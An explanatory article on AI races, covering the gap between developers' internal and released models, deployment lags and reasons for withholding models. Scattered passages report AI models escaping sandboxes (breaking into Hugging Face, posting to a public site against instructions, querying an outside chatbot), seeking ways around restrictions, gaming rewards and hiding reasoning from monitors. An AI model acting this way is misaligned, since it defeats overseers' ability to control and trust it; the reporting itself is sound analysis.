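# Unreleased AI capabilities as a source of uncertainty in AI races

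## What rivals in an AI race can and cannot see

An AI race is a competition to build advanced artificial intelligence in which the largest reward goes to whoever succeeds first. The idea comes from the economics of patent races, where several firms pay for research and only one gets the patent. Second place in AI is usually worth something, so *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) uses the milder phrase "winner takes more". A company can try to build a long technical lead or stay just behind the leader, but either plan requires some idea of how advanced its rivals' technology is.

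Racing means developing at or near full speed, or cutting safety effort, to get or stay ahead. Careful testing takes money and staff but does little to improve a company's position, so each competitor has a reason to cut it back. In the worst case, they all cut so much that winning is barely worthwhile, even with all the advantages of being first. Pacing, the opposite of racing, means holding development to a speed that safety work can match, on condition that rivals do the same. A company that cannot see what its rivals are doing has trouble checking whether they meet that condition.

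Companies and states both compete in AI races, often together. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on a series of simulation games about AI development. The competitors were usually companies backed by states, though companies sometimes raced each other without that backing. In a large minority of games, companies gave way to states competing directly, which often required a government to nationalise its AI companies because they were better at the research. These patterns reflect what players found plausible, and governments may act differently.

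Companies compete for revenue and for a market position that latecomers cannot take from them. For states, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the usual reasoning from international relations: no higher authority protects them, so each guards its power relative to the others, and AI could change both economic power (by automating labour) and military power. American officials openly talk this way, and their AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that is generally smarter than people. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who considers the contest between the US and China largely a Western fiction and sees the real race as one among mostly American companies.

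This disagreement matters less for hidden capability than it might, because a Chinese ministry and a Californian start-up would both start assessing a company's AI by looking at the products it sells.

### Internal models and released ones

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, released or not. An internal model is one that a developer or government has not made available to the public. Internal deployment means that a developer's own staff and systems use a model, for example to write code or run experiments for the next model.

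Researchers define internal deployment differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) restricts the term to systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the task instead, because the narrower definition leaves out models that customers can also use but that do sensitive work inside the company, such as generating training data or maintaining the development infrastructure. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also counts a released model when staff run it with enhanced capabilities, wider access or fewer safety filters. The wider definitions are useful for thinking about rivals because they cover models that are public but still partly hidden.

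Release means giving outsiders access, which can be partial or full. Delaney and colleagues describe the case of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026. On 7 April, the company announced the model and gave it to a small set of cybersecurity partners, with no plan to sell it generally. Outsiders had no official word of the model for those six weeks, and after the announcement most of them had only a description, because only the partners could test it. Companies use other models internally for weeks or months before a full release, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that they may never release some of them.

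Once a model is on sale, a rival can buy access, test it with its own questions, and repeat the test if the result looks odd. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, the rival can also run it on its own machines and modify it. Comparisons between developers rest largely on this kind of access. For instance, the research group Epoch AI maintains an index that combines test results into one capability score, and it finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. That figure covers only models that outsiders know about, not those the same developers have kept internal.

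A rival can learn about a developer's internal model from the developer's statements, its published results, and gossip. These sources can be informative. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentioned insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities. But the developer chooses most of what rivals learn, and nobody outside can rerun its tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, complained in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* about laboratories that develop models in secret and announce them only on release.

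### Five things a developer can hide

The clearest example of a capability that rivals cannot fully see is a stronger, unreleased model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they have released. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these, a research version of the company's Claude model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years. A rival can infer from the proof that the model exists and is extraordinarily good at mathematics, but can infer much less about how well it writes code or what it costs to run. The company may also never intend to sell the stronger model. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence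 Explosions* expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models "distilled" from it, which means trained to imitate it. Rivals could then test only the distilled models.

A developer can also run the same model with far more computing power per question. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model generates intermediate steps before its final answer, and that it tends to do better with more computing power for those steps, especially on hard problems in mathematics, software and science. Two organisations with identical models can therefore get quite different results. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies use "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. That figure is a rough remark, not a measurement,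 but it is hard to doubt that the companies use more, since they control the machines. A well-funded rival could narrow the gap by paying for more computation on each question, but it would still have to guess how much the developer uses.

Developers also remove or restrict abilities before release. Stix and colleagues cite limits on running code, internet access and lasting memory. Companies train public models to refuse dangerous requests, while their researchers keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with everything. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview to test how much the model helps people with virology protocols, according to Delaney and colleagues. A rival that asks the public version the same questions may get a refusal, which is weak evidence about what the model could have answered. Rivals may also underestimate the model at ordinary work, because safeguards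 often reduce capability somewhat, according to Stix and colleagues.

Unpublished methods are harder for rivals to see than any model. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine internal data on its research but kept the right to redact what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Competitors now know that Anthropic has information it thinks could speed up their work, but not what that information is. A hidden method may also make no difference to any current product, so a rival that has matched a developer's latest release can still be well behind on the next one.

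Outsiders can also easily miss how much AI is accelerating a developer's own research. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though Mowshowitz puts the uncertainty range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. As Mowshowitz explains, someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump at Mythos, but adding the internal models to the chart rules this out.

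Anthropic's public account was also more reassuring than its private one. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that models from July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

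Insiders can also be unsure. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers shared the uncertainty. Stix and colleagues write that developers may discover what an internal model can do only by using it. The usual simplifying assumption that each competitor knows its own position exactly and guesses only at the others' therefore slightly overstates what competitors know.

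### A gap of known size and a gap of unknown size

The internal–public gap is the capability of a developer's best internal model minus that of its best released model. It cannot be negative, because the developer has its released models too. Rivals can therefore use a release to set a lower bound on the developer's capability, but not an upper bound.

Suppose company B wants to know whether it is ahead of company A. B knows how good its own best internal model is, and it can test A's best released model. Its true lead is then:

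B's lead = (B's internal capability − A's released capability) − A's internal–public gap

In a hypothetical example, B's internal model scores 170 on an index and A's released model scores 160, so B appears to lead by 10 points. If B knows that A's internal model scores 6 points higher than its released one, B can calculate that it leads by 4. But if B knows only that this gap is between 0 and 20 points, B could be anywhere from 10 points ahead to 10 points behind. If every value in that range is equally likely, B has a one-half chance of being ahead.

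The same ignorance would do much less harm in a lopsided race. If B appeared to lead by 30 points, it would be ahead by at least 10 whatever A was hiding. An unknown gap puts the order of the competitors in doubt only when it could be larger than the apparent lead, so it is mainly a problem in close races.

A third party, such as a government, that compares two companies by their releases alone will get both their order and the distance between them right if both hold back equally. The comparison is wrong to the extent that one company holds back more than the other. In Epoch AI's comparison, open-weight models are four months behind closed ones, which corresponds to 8 points on its index. The real gap would be 16 points if the closed developers were hiding 8 points more than the open-weight ones, and zero if the open-weight developers were hiding 8 points more.

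Knowing the delay before release would help an outsider estimate a developer's unreleased capabilities, but the outsider would also need to know how fast the developer is progressing, which developers hide too. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, points out that the same delay amounts to a larger gap in capability as progress speeds up. Epoch AI's figures imply a pace of about 2 points a month, at which a three-month delay hides 6 points. At twice that pace, the same delay hides 12.

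The gap between a developer's public and unreleased models can also vary by subject. Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes how OpenAI, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, was holding back another model that had reached gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition. That result showed a gap in mathematics, but not how far ahead the unreleased model was in other subjects. Rivals of a secret state programme may not even have a public model to estimate from, since a government need not release anything.

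In theoretical models of races, information is private when each competitor knows only its own capability, and public when every competitor knows everyone's. Real races fall somewhere between the two. How close they come to public information depends on how well outsiders can estimate a developer's unreleased capabilities. A separate question is whether the remaining uncertainty makes competitors race harder.

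Uncertainty about rivals' unreleased capabilities could speed up a race, since a company that fears it is behind may hurry. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for the premise that fear of being behind makes companies hurry. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind drove unsafe choices. But a competitor that may be behind is in a different position from one that knows it is, and knowledge can also make a race worse. Charnock and colleagues, who want developers to disclose more, warn that if one developer revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal use, its competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own internal research.

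## From the end of training to public release

Even a developer that wants to sell every model as soon as possible has capabilities that its products lack, because its staff can use a model well before customers can. The deployment lag is the time between when a developer has a capability and when outsiders can observe it through release. This lag leaves rivals uncertain about what the developer can currently do, even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

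### The steps and their overlaps

Training a language model has two main parts. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of text. In post-training, the developer turns the result into a useful assistant, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly and an automated system rewards the better attempts. The developer saves copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints or snapshots. Staff can start using a good checkpoint while training continues, so the end of training is not a sharply defined moment.

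In one well-documented example, Anthropic staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic changed the model's training at several points because of bad behaviour in earlier versions. It had also shared some of those versions with a few outside pilot users, so training overlapped with both staff use and some outside use.

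Overlapping the steps can shorten the lag a great deal, because a step adds to the delay only if something else has to wait for it. Suppose the last stretch of reinforcement learning takes six weeks, staff trials take four and outside testing takes three. Done one after another, they take thirteen weeks. If staff and outside testers can work on checkpoints during the last month of training, the developer could launch soon after the six weeks end.

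Reinforcement learning can also be delayed. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which announced new safeguards for training. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. A pause like this makes customers wait longer, but it does not widen the internal–public gap much, because the internal models stop improving too. The gap grows more when a finished model waits for approval while the developer trains its successor.

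Anthropic used to let staff use a new model snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour check during which only a small group could use the model. Testers ran about a dozen quick assessments, including replaying a week of real coding requests from staff and trying to get the model to steal its own weights (the trained parameters).

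The check caused a one-day delay but missed the most worrying behaviour, which was discovered only when staff later used the model. Anthropic concluded that the short window had encouraged testers to look for the most blatant failures. A longer check would lengthen the lag, but part of the company's remedy is to rehearse the tests on earlier snapshots, which need not add any delay.

Problems during staff use can cause delays of much more than a day. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. When a small number of staff used it, it kept looking for ways around its restrictions. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, improved the model's training and built a monitor that could interrupt it. OpenAI then restored access, again on a limited basis. The model was still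 in restricted internal use about two months after OpenAI publicly announced its disproof of a well-known conjecture in geometry.

In one of those incidents, a piece of OpenAI's internal capability became public without any release. The model was told to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its isolated environment and then used a public website to post a better method for training small language models. OpenAI took the post down quickly, but other people had already seen the method and used it in record-setting entries to a public contest.

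Outside testing can only partly overlap with staff use. Test results are most useful when they describe the version that customers will get, so at least some testing has to wait until training is over. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government organisations, to test for dangers such as hacking and help with weapons. Most of the results that Anthropic published come from the final snapshot.

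Many launches then begin with restricted access. Mythos Preview never got past this step. The restriction was much shorter for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got the model that day, and paying users and outside software developers were to follow "over the coming days". In the meantime, a rival with a contact at one of the first organisations could have learned a lot about it.

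Developers may also spend time making a model cheaper to run, for example by distilling it into a smaller one. There is little public evidence on how long this takes. This work doesn't have to delay the launch, because a company can first sell the expensive version to customers who will pay for it and release a cheaper one later.

### OpenAI's staged review

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The review covers both the model and its safeguards.

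During research, the model runs on isolated machines with no internet connection, because OpenAI does not yet trust the model's own training to prevent harm. When staff use it in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around security restrictions and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. Before public release, OpenAI must run more safety tests, have outsiders test the most capable models, and review the warnings that its monitors raised during staff use. A very short period of staff use would leave few warnings to review, so this rule gives the company a reason not to rush that stage.

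The rule sets the order of the stages for each model. As 日本時事新聞 describes it, OpenAI can train the next model while staff try out the current one, so internal capability can keep growing during a review. OpenAI may also stop training or cancel a release if the evidence of safety is too weak. It halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a model in training exploited a configuration fault to send questions to an outside chatbot.

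Astra went through an early form of this process. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that the model had to pass before staff could use it, then a period of restricted use, then wider use as a coding agent. The card gives no date for the start of staff use, so an outsider can work out the order of events but not how long staff had the model before its release.

OpenAI would like to add a checkpoint earlier in the process, during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. That would slow the growth of internal capability as well as its release.

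### Why no single lag exists

The dated cases give lags from about two weeks to seven months, mostly because they measure different things.

| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training ends, August 2022 | Public release, 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o3 | OpenAI announces results, 20 December 2024 | Public release, 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff get an early version, 24 February 2026 | Selected partners get access, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
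| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI calls it "upcoming", 18 August 2026 | First customers get access, 3 September 2026 | 16 days |

The release dates for GPT-4 and o3, an early OpenAI reasoning model, come from Epoch AI's data. The figures for o3 and Astra measure the time from announcement to release, so the true lags were longer, since both existed before they were announced. Rivals knew about o3 for almost four months before they could buy access and test it.

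The table counts GPT-4's days from the end of training, but Mythos Preview's from an early version that Anthropic was still training. The difference between the two figures therefore does not show that developers have become several times faster since GPT-4. Mythos Preview's figure would be less than 42 days if it were also counted from the end of training. Counting from the first checkpoint to show unusual ability would make it more than 42, because Anthropic saw signs of very strong capabilities before it gave the model to staff.

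Measuring the lag before public release from the first checkpoint that staff could use shows when the developer began to benefit from the model. But that checkpoint may be much weaker than the released product, so this method can overstate how long the developer had the finished capability. Measuring from the final model avoids that mistake but leaves out the weeks in which staff were already getting useful work from earlier versions. Either starting point is valid, but a reported lag is hard to interpret unless the starting point is stated.

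The end point is just as hard to define, because Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. On 9 June 2026 it released a more capable model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for vetted partners (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). If Fable 5's release is the end point, the public got a model at least as capable as Mythos Preview 105 days after staff got Mythos Preview.

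Even after the public release, outsiders could not fully test some abilities. When a request to Fable 5 touches on hacking, biology or the development of frontier AI, an older and weaker Claude model may answer instead. A rival AI company could therefore buy access to Fable 5 and still not find out how much the underlying model helps with building frontier AI, which may be what the company most wants to know.

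The lag between the end of training and public release is even harder to measure for OpenAI's 2025 mathematics-olympiad model, which the company held back when it launched GPT-5. If a developer uses what it learned from a research model to improve a later product, the public gets the ability without the model ever being released, so no launch date marks the end of the lag.

### How much a lag hides

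A newly released model shows roughly what its developer could do one lag ago. The internal–public gap is whatever the developer has gained since then:

gap = speed of progress × lag

The earlier example, in which a three-month lag hides 6 points at 2 points a month and 12 at twice that pace, applies this formula and does not measure any company's gap. Other figures from Epoch AI's index give a slower pace. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 158.2. That is 8 points in eight and a half months, or about 1 point a month, so a three-month lag would hide only about 3 points. The proportion is more reliable than the numbers, because a constant lag hides twice as much when the pace doubles, whatever the starting pace.

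If a developer's rate of progress doubled, it would have to halve its lag, say from three months to six weeks, to keep the gap from growing. This matters now because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If progress speeds up during the lag, the formula should use the average speed over that period.

The formula gives the gap on launch day, when it is smallest. Afterwards the released model stays the same while the internal ones improve. If a developer gains 2 points a month, has a three-month lag and launches a model every two months, its gap is 6 points on launch day, grows to 10 just before the next launch, and then falls back to 6. A rival that doesn't account for the time since the last launch could misjudge the gap by 4 points.

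### What shortens and lengthens the lag

Competition and revenue push developers to release sooner. An unreleased model earns nothing from customers, and it becomes less valuable as rivals catch up. Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said at the launch that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) includes an analyst's view that OpenAI had been releasing models more slowly than its rivals. This may have hurried the launch, but an analyst's remark is weak evidence of what happened inside the company.

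Safety testing and security measures delay release, and they take more effort as models become more dangerous. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Astra was the first model to reach that level, which it did in cybersecurity. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints, monitored its tool use, and paused any internal work with Astra models that did not yet meet the new requirements.

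Despite these requirements, the wait at the very end was short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold, and the first customers had it two days later. Much of the safety work was already done by then, since the company had been preparing for that finding for at least two weeks.

Scarce computing power can also delay a release. Developers need chips to train the next model, to run the current one for staff and to serve customers, and a popular launch leaves fewer for training and staff use. Safeguards also use computing power. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra that it monitors all customer use in which the model operates tools, at "significant compute cost". A company short of chips may prefer to launch late, or to a few customers at first.

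Faster progress could either lengthen or shorten the release lag. More capable models need more safeguards, which take time, but a delayed model also goes out of date sooner, which gives developers a reason to hurry. The dated cases measure the lag from too many different starting points to show which effect is stronger. If progress doubled from 2 to 4 points a month and the lag grew from three months to four, the capability gap would rise from 6 points to 16. If competition instead cut the lag to one month at that faster pace, the gap would fall to 4 points.

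## Why developers and states hold capabilities back

Testing explains some of the delay before a release, but developers also hold models back on purpose, for reasons ranging from fear of hackers to a shortage of chips. A rival that knew the reason would know much more about the unreleased model, including whether its developer is using it.

### Danger of misuse

A company has much less say over who its customers are than over who it hires, so if a model would help criminals, the simplest precaution is not to sell it.

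An early case was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried about misuse such as spam and propaganda, so it described the full model in a paper but released only a version with 124 million parameters, less than a tenth of the full size. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. The pauses between releases left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

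Other groups soon matched GPT-2's abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* mentions conversations with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and by then the chip company Nvidia had trained one about five times as large. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the caution worked or that the danger was never great. Oren Etzioni, whose research institute had also staged a release, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Rivals had little uncertainty about what OpenAI was withholding, because the GPT-2 paper described it.

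Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger in 2026. Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown security holes in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders want that ability as much as attackers do, so Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for security work only. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Microsoft and Google among the partners, along with more than 40 other organisations. Google also builds frontier models, so Anthropic was evidently willing to let at least one direct competitor see what the model could do.

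The system card states that Anthropic's safety policy did not require any of this, so a rival that had studied the policy would have had no reason to predict the decision. The decision was also short-lived. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company was selling a public version, Claude Fable 5, less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic may have needed that time to build better safeguards, or commercial pressure may have shortened it.

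Developers and states that withhold a capability for fear of misuse tend to reveal a lot about it, because defenders can prepare only for threats they know about. Anthropic, for example, published 244 pages on a model that almost nobody could buy.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, released its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro but held back part of its hacking ability, which had improved steadily during training. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then measured the effect on an internal test that gives the model a program's source code, a short hint, and three attempts to take control by exploiting a recently disclosed flaw.

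A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The removal doubled the failure rate, but the model was still very capable at hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. A competing open model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, solved 85.7%, so the removal dropped Moonshot's model below this competitor.

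Developers rarely publish measurements of the gap between their internal and public models, but Moonshot has done so for hacking. The gap was at least 9.5 percentage points on its test, and it could be larger if the company has an undisclosed model that is better at hacking.

Open-weight developers have a particular reason to be careful, since they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot defended the release partly by saying that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If closed developers withheld their best hacking models for longer, Moonshot would have to remove more hacking ability to make the same claim.

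### Doubts about control

A model can also be dangerous without a malicious user. In November 2026, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. One worry is that reinforcement learning teaches models to game their rewards, sometimes by getting around safeguards. Another is that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to monitors, which makes them harder to test.

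OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither company disputed that the stronger models exist. The article is poor evidence of how common these doubts are, because its sources are anonymous and alarmed employees are probably more willing than contented ones to talk to a journalist.

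Anthropic's reply is also a good objection to internal-only models. A model that nobody can control may do more damage inside the company than outside it, because inside it can reach source code and the machines that train its successor. A developer that worried only about control would also restrict its own staff's use, as OpenAI did with its long-horizon model. A developer that lets staff use a model freely but refuses to sell it either trusts its own monitoring much more than its customers' or has another reason for keeping the model to itself.

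Outsiders learn about control problems mostly from leaks and accidents. The break-in at Hugging Face showed them that OpenAI had unreleased models capable of it, but they learned little about what else those models could do.

### Protecting a lead from copying

Rivals can distil a released model by training their own models on its answers. In 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. Forkast quotes the accusation as one of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation".

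The public evidence for the accusation is suggestive at best. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats K3's weakness at exploiting software flaws as some support for it. This makes sense if Fable passes hacking requests to a weaker model, because anyone copying Fable would then learn little about hacking. But K3 would show the same weakness if its developer had put less effort into security tasks. K3.1 Pro scored much higher after much more reinforcement learning on the same base model, which also fits that explanation.

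If Kratsios is right, copying can be very quick. Fable went on sale on 9 June, and by Forkast's account Moonshot published K3's weights less than seven weeks later, about a week before 1 August. A developer with a three-month lead would have to take that risk seriously. The developer can prevent copying entirely by not releasing the model, or limit it by selling a weaker one.

Developers also keep research results to themselves. Anthropic explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it generally does not publish work that makes models more capable, because it does not want to speed up the field. This is a safety argument, but a company that cared only about profit would also withhold such work. Stix and colleagues warned in 2025 that companies might stop telling competitors anything about their best work.

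Unpublished research leaves hardly any evidence, since a team that has found something and kept quiet looks the same as a team that has found nothing. At most, a rival may notice that a prolific research group has stopped publishing.

### An exclusive research tool

Stix and colleagues also give the main argument for keeping a model for internal use. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. If a model could do their jobs, a company with hundreds of researchers could work as if it had tens of millions, and the resulting progress might be worth far more than sales of the model. In a market where the winner takes nearly everything, the company would also want to deny competitors the same help, so it might release nothing until it had a product they could not match.

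A company can use a model internally and sell it at the same time, so withholding the model extends the company's lead only to the extent that access would have helped competitors. Suppose that two companies each improve by 2 points a month, and that the leader's new model would speed up anyone's research by half. If the leader sells the model, both companies improve by 3 points a month and the lead stays the same. If the leader keeps it, the lead grows by 1 point a month, or 6 points in half a year. The leader has to weigh that gain against the lost sales, and the gain is smaller if the rival soon builds an equivalent model.

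Stix and colleagues acknowledge finding only limited evidence of the practice, and their examples do not fit the argument closely. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which generates speech, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024, but Stix and colleagues attribute the delay to caution. Meta kept its tool for writing software tests internal, but that tool was narrow. The closest example is Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that announced in 2024 that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, so everything it builds before then would presumably stay inside the company.

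Anthropic and OpenAI have kept releasing strong models since that argument appeared. A company can also compromise by selling a model but limiting how much it helps with research, as Anthropic does by restricting what Fable 5 does for frontier AI developers. Whatever Anthropic's motive, the restriction lets it earn money from the model while giving competitors less help in catching up.

If a company gains from keeping a capability to itself, outsiders may not notice until its products improve faster than its staff and chips would explain.

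### Cost and scarce chips

Some models may stay internal because they are too expensive to serve to many people. A company short of chips might also earn more in the long run by using them for research than by renting them to customers.

Good evidence that running costs keep models from wide release is hard to find, because companies rarely publish those costs. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists the partners' prices as $25 and $125, apparently per million tokens (fragments of words) read and written. By September, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, the public could buy a later model, Fable 5.1, for $10 and $50. The higher prices are consistent with a model that was too costly to run for a mass market. But prices may not reflect running costs, and Anthropic attributed its decision "largely" to hacking skills, which allows for other reasons but doesn't show that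 there were any.

High prices, tight usage limits and waiting lists are the visible signs that a developer is holding capabilities back. Strong demand for an ordinary model can also cause all of these, so a rival can learn little from them.

### Avoiding a race or a regulator

A release shows competitors what is possible and how much customers will pay for it. A developer that fears a race might therefore keep a breakthrough secret, even if the model is harmless.

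Anthropic had a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but chose to use it for safety research rather than release it, according to the company's March 2023 account. It began deploying Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Stix and colleagues cite an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The public waited about a year for Claude, longer than for any of the models with clearly dated lags.

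The motive is harder to verify than the delay. The 2023 account mentions a general wish not to speed up AI progress, but the explicit concern about a race comes from later interviews with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* describes a decision in the summer of 2022 to continue internal testing, partly to avoid setting off a race. In February 2026, according to NDTV, Amodei said on a podcast that the company had been "worried that it would kick off an arms race". The three accounts are compatible, but all come from a company that benefits from a reputation for restraint.

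Perrigo estimates that holding back Claude cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei believes the company probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. One company can delay a race only until another is ready to launch, and this race started when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Amodei thinks the world gained a few months, which is possible but can't be checked, since nobody knows how OpenAI would have responded to an earlier Claude.

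A developer might similarly avoid a launch that would alarm regulators. ChatGPT drew their attention to AI, according to Perrigo. There is no well-documented case of a company withholding a model for this reason, but a company that did so would be unlikely to admit it.

### State secrecy

Governments keep many military and intelligence capabilities secret because they stop working once the target knows about them. An enemy that suspects its code has been broken, for example, will change it. Stix and colleagues quote a comparison with wartime codebreakers, who gained a decisive advantage from an ability that few people knew existed.

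Hacking models work in much the same way. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find security holes so they could repair them, which usually means telling the people responsible for the software. An intelligence agency that wanted to exploit the same holes would keep them secret. A defender therefore has reason to reveal at least some of what its model can do, while an attacker has reason to conceal everything.

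No public source documents a government that secretly holds a model stronger than the best commercial ones. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a successful secret programme would leave no public evidence either. Governments can get unusual capabilities without building their own model. For example, Axios reported that Anthropic deployed the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government.

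Export rules can show what a state considers sensitive. According to AsiaOne, China proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and to restrict exports of tools that find security holes. The draft shows that officials take these abilities seriously, but it doesn't show how good China's own tools are.

### The pull towards release

Developers also have a strong financial incentive to release their models. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, puts Anthropic on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, or $1.25 billion a week. The company would not lose all of that by withholding one model, because customers would keep paying for the older ones, but they would start to leave once a competitor sold something better.

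The need for investment also gives companies a reason to release capabilities. In 2024 Amodei expected training a frontier model to cost about $1 billion that year, and Perrigo thought the next generation might cost $10 billion. A company that needs such sums has to show investors that people will pay for the results.

Releases also help developers recruit, because researchers like to work on things people use. They help improve the product too, because customers find faults that staff miss. There is little public evidence on how much either benefit matters.

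Developers can get some of the benefits of releasing a model without releasing it. When an unreleased model proves a famous theorem, investors and potential recruits hear about it, but competitors still cannot buy access. Withholding a model can even help a developer's business. Perrigo found that many people in AI safety took Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude as a sign that it put safety ahead of money.

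### Leaders and followers

Most of these reasons apply more strongly to a leader. Competitors gain little from copying a model that is worse than their own, and a follower's model adds little danger if criminals can already use a better one. Moonshot's rule on hacking explicitly allows an open model to be dangerous as long as others are more dangerous. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it released Claude after the best public models had nearly caught up.

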